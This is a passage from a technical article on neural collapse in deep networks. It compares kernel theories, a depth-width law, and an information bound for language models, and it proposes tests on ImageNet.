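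Pairs of an image with itself count too. For the cats and dogs from earlier, the three averages are 10, 9 and 5, so the traces are 1 and 4, as before.

This makes it possible to study very wide networks, whose kernels have known formulas. One formula describes a network with random weights before training. Another, the neural tangent kernel, describes a network trained in such small steps that its features hardly change. Kothapalli and Tirer apply both to two classes of single numbers on opposite sides of zero, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂². A neuron that sets negative values to zero responds either to positive or to negative inputs, so the features of the two classes are perpendicular, with lengths proportional to |x|. For balanced classes, the trace ratio is then about

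2(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁² + μ₂²)

Kothapalli and Tirer print the denominator as (μ₁ − μ₂)², which seems to be a mistake. For means of −2 and 2 and variances of 0.25, their formula gives 0.06 and the formula above gives 0.125, while they measured about 0.11.

In this example, a class with four times the input variance also has four times the feature variance, so the theory predicts more spread for diverse classes. The spread also depends on the activation function. With an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs, the measured trace ratio was only about 0.008, because very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

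But these kernels don't capture most of what training does. The tangent kernel's features are no more collapsed than the untrained network's, although the kernel is supposed to describe training. Kothapalli and Tirer therefore also tested a kernel that adapts to the labels, which earlier researchers had derived for wide but finite networks. For a width of 2,000 it behaved much like the untrained network, but for 500 it gave noticeably less spread, as training did. However, when the two classes overlapped and the inputs had 64 or 128 dimensions, the trained network's trace ratio was almost twice what the adaptive kernel predicted. ImageNet's classes also overlap, so the kernel may underestimate the spread there too.

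### A constant reduction per layer

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* gives the rate at which the trace ratio falls from layer to layer. It describes the most probable features of a network without nonlinear functions, given random initial beliefs about the weights and a little noise in the labels. After L hidden layers,

trace ratio = trace ratio of the inputs × (t_W / t_B)^L

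t_W = 1 − C/width

t_B = 1 + (r − C)/width

Apart from the layers' overall scaling, which cancels, t_W and t_B are the factors by which each layer multiplies the variance within and between classes. The number r is smaller when the last layer separates the classes more strongly, and it solves the equation

a = r (1 + (r − C)/width)^L

in which a depends on the input data and the assumed size of the weights. Each layer reduces the trace ratio by a factor of about 1 − r/width, so the total reduction is about e^(−rL/width).

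For example, let a be 10 and the number of classes 10. Then r is also 10, whatever the width:

| Classes | Hidden layers | Width | Factor per layer | Trace ratio that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.980 | 36% |
| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.990 | 61% |
| 20 | 50 | 500 | 0.969 | 20% |

Two of these trends are the opposite of what researchers have found in image classifiers. In the table, wider networks keep more spread, but on CIFAR-10 images with random labels they collapsed more. More classes lead to less spread in the table, but ImageNet has more classes and more spread than the small datasets. The ImageNet comparison is not decisive, because its photographs also differ from those in the small datasets.

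The theory matches simulations in its own setting. In networks with 16 layers of 256 neurons, trained on four Gaussian classes, the trace ratio fell by the predicted factor after a slower start. In a nonlinear network with three hidden layers, the ratio also fell with depth, but the deeper layers collapsed more than the theory predicts.

The law cannot explain why spread differs between classes, because it assumes that training samples are interchangeable, which gives every class the same spread. It includes diversity only as a property of the whole dataset. For Gaussian inputs with fixed class means, more noise raises the initial trace ratio and slows its fall.

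### Spread that stores information

Abrahao (2026) argues in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that spread in language models is stored information rather than unfinished collapse. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so each token is a class and the text before it corresponds to the image. Abrahao groups tokens into categories and proves a lower bound for a category of two tokens.

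Let q(h) be the probability that the model gives to a when the next token is either a or b. It is a logistic function of ⟨u, h⟩ plus a constant, where u is the difference between the two tokens' classifier rows and has length at most R. Let q̄ be the average of q, and let I be the average relative entropy between q and q̄, which measures how much the preceding text reveals about the choice. Then the average squared distance D between the features in this category and their mean satisfies

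D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof has three steps:

1. The relative entropy is at most (q − q̄)²/(q̄(1 − q̄)), so the variance of q is at least q̄(1 − q̄) I.
2. The slope of the logistic function is never above 1/4, so the variance of ⟨u, h⟩ is at least 16 times the variance of q.
3. The variance of ⟨u, h⟩ is at most R²D.

Suppose q is 0.9 in half of the texts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5, I is 0.37, and the bound requires D to be at least 1.47/R². The true minimum is 4.8/R², because ⟨u, h⟩ has to differ by 4.4 between the two groups. For larger categories, Abrahao only conjectures a similar bound.

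The bound does not fully support the title. D is the spread of a whole category, so it includes the distance between the category's two tokens, a and b. If all texts followed by a had one feature vector and all texts followed by b had another, NC1 would hold exactly and D would still be positive. The bound also tends to zero as R grows, so a model with large classifier weights can satisfy it with very little spread.

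Abrahao also measured 14 pretrained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scatter among texts with the same next token, which is the within-class spread of NC1, made up 79 to 91% of the total variance in 13 of them and 69% in the other. The range for the 13 models corresponds to a trace ratio of roughly 4 to 10, similar to the 2.8 to 10 in Xu and Liu's ImageNet networks.

However, this large share does not vary consistently with the information in the bound. Abrahao estimated the information for each category in four models and compared it with different parts of the variance. The distance between the means of different tokens in a category rose with the information in all 16 combinations of model and grouping, but neither the within-token scatter nor the total variance had a consistent relationship with the information. So the part that behaves as the theory suggests is a difference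 between classes, which neural collapse allows. The within-token scatter may still store information useful for other predictions, but this test does not show that it does.

*Linguistic Collapse* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its 230 small language models (3.4 to 205 million parameters) came closer to collapse with greater size and longer training, and the more collapsed models predicted new text better. But the models were far from the usual conditions for collapse, with 29,233 token classes of very unequal frequency, at most 1,024 feature dimensions, no more than ten epochs of training, and ambiguous labels. For example, more than half of the training sequences start with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of these continue with a comma.

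Moving towards collapse is compatible with a large remaining spread, but the trend itself is also doubtful. *Linguistic Collapse* measures spread by

(v_i + v_j) / (2‖μ_i − μ_j‖⁴)

The usual class-distance normalised variance divides the within-class variance by the squared distance between class means. If the distance is raised to the fourth power instead, doubling all features divides the result by four without changing the geometry, so a model with longer features looks more collapsed. Abrahao reports that a modification of this kind produced a false hundredfold trend with model size in an earlier version of the 2026 paper. With the usual measure, the 14 models show no consistent trend.

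The last two steps of the bound are the useful ones for image classifiers, and they also apply to the images of a single class. If a network gives different probabilities to images with the same label, their features must differ. Suppose a network choosing between "tabby" and "tiger cat" gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for half of the tabby photographs and 0.65 for the others. The spread of the tabby class is then at least 0.36/R². Once the network has memorised the labels and every correct label has a probability above 0.99, the guaranteed minimum is at most 0.0004/R². Ambiguous classes should therefore have more spread in an ordinary ImageNet network, but this reason for spread largely disappears in the terminal phase.

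### Tests on ImageNet

Researchers do not seem to have tested any of these theories on ImageNet. Training one network as in 2020 and recording the spread of each class at every layer would provide most of the data needed to test them.

| Theory | More spread for diverse classes? | ImageNet result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collapse model | Only if the layer before already has it | From one layer to the next, the spread of hard classes shrinks by a very different factor from that of easy ones |
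| Shallow networks | Diverse classes are less likely to collapse exactly, but the amount of spread is unknown | Much wider networks, trained close to the minimum with a feature penalty, keep the same spread |
| Kernels | Yes, in proportion to the variance of the inputs in the simplest case | The variance of a class's pixels does not predict its feature spread |
| Depth-width law | No, every class has the same spread | Doubling the width does not slow the fall from layer to layer |
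| Information bound | Only if the network's predictions vary more within them | Large spread remains when the network is nearly certain of every training label |

Existing evidence counts against two of these theories as explanations for ImageNet. Cui and colleagues found more feature variance in hard classes, which contradicts the depth-width law's equal spread across classes. Papyan and colleagues' networks kept a substantial spread after fitting nearly all their training images, so uncertainty about the labels is unlikely to be its main cause. High accuracy does not guarantee high certainty, however, and those networks' predicted probabilities would show how much uncertainty remained.

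The near-collapse model is the easiest to extend to a real network, because researchers can measure both sets of features. They could use only easy classes to fit a single matrix that maps deviations in one layer to deviations in the next, then check how well it predicts the deviations in hard classes. Accurate predictions would mean that the inequality comes from earlier layers, and repeating the test layer by layer would show where it begins.
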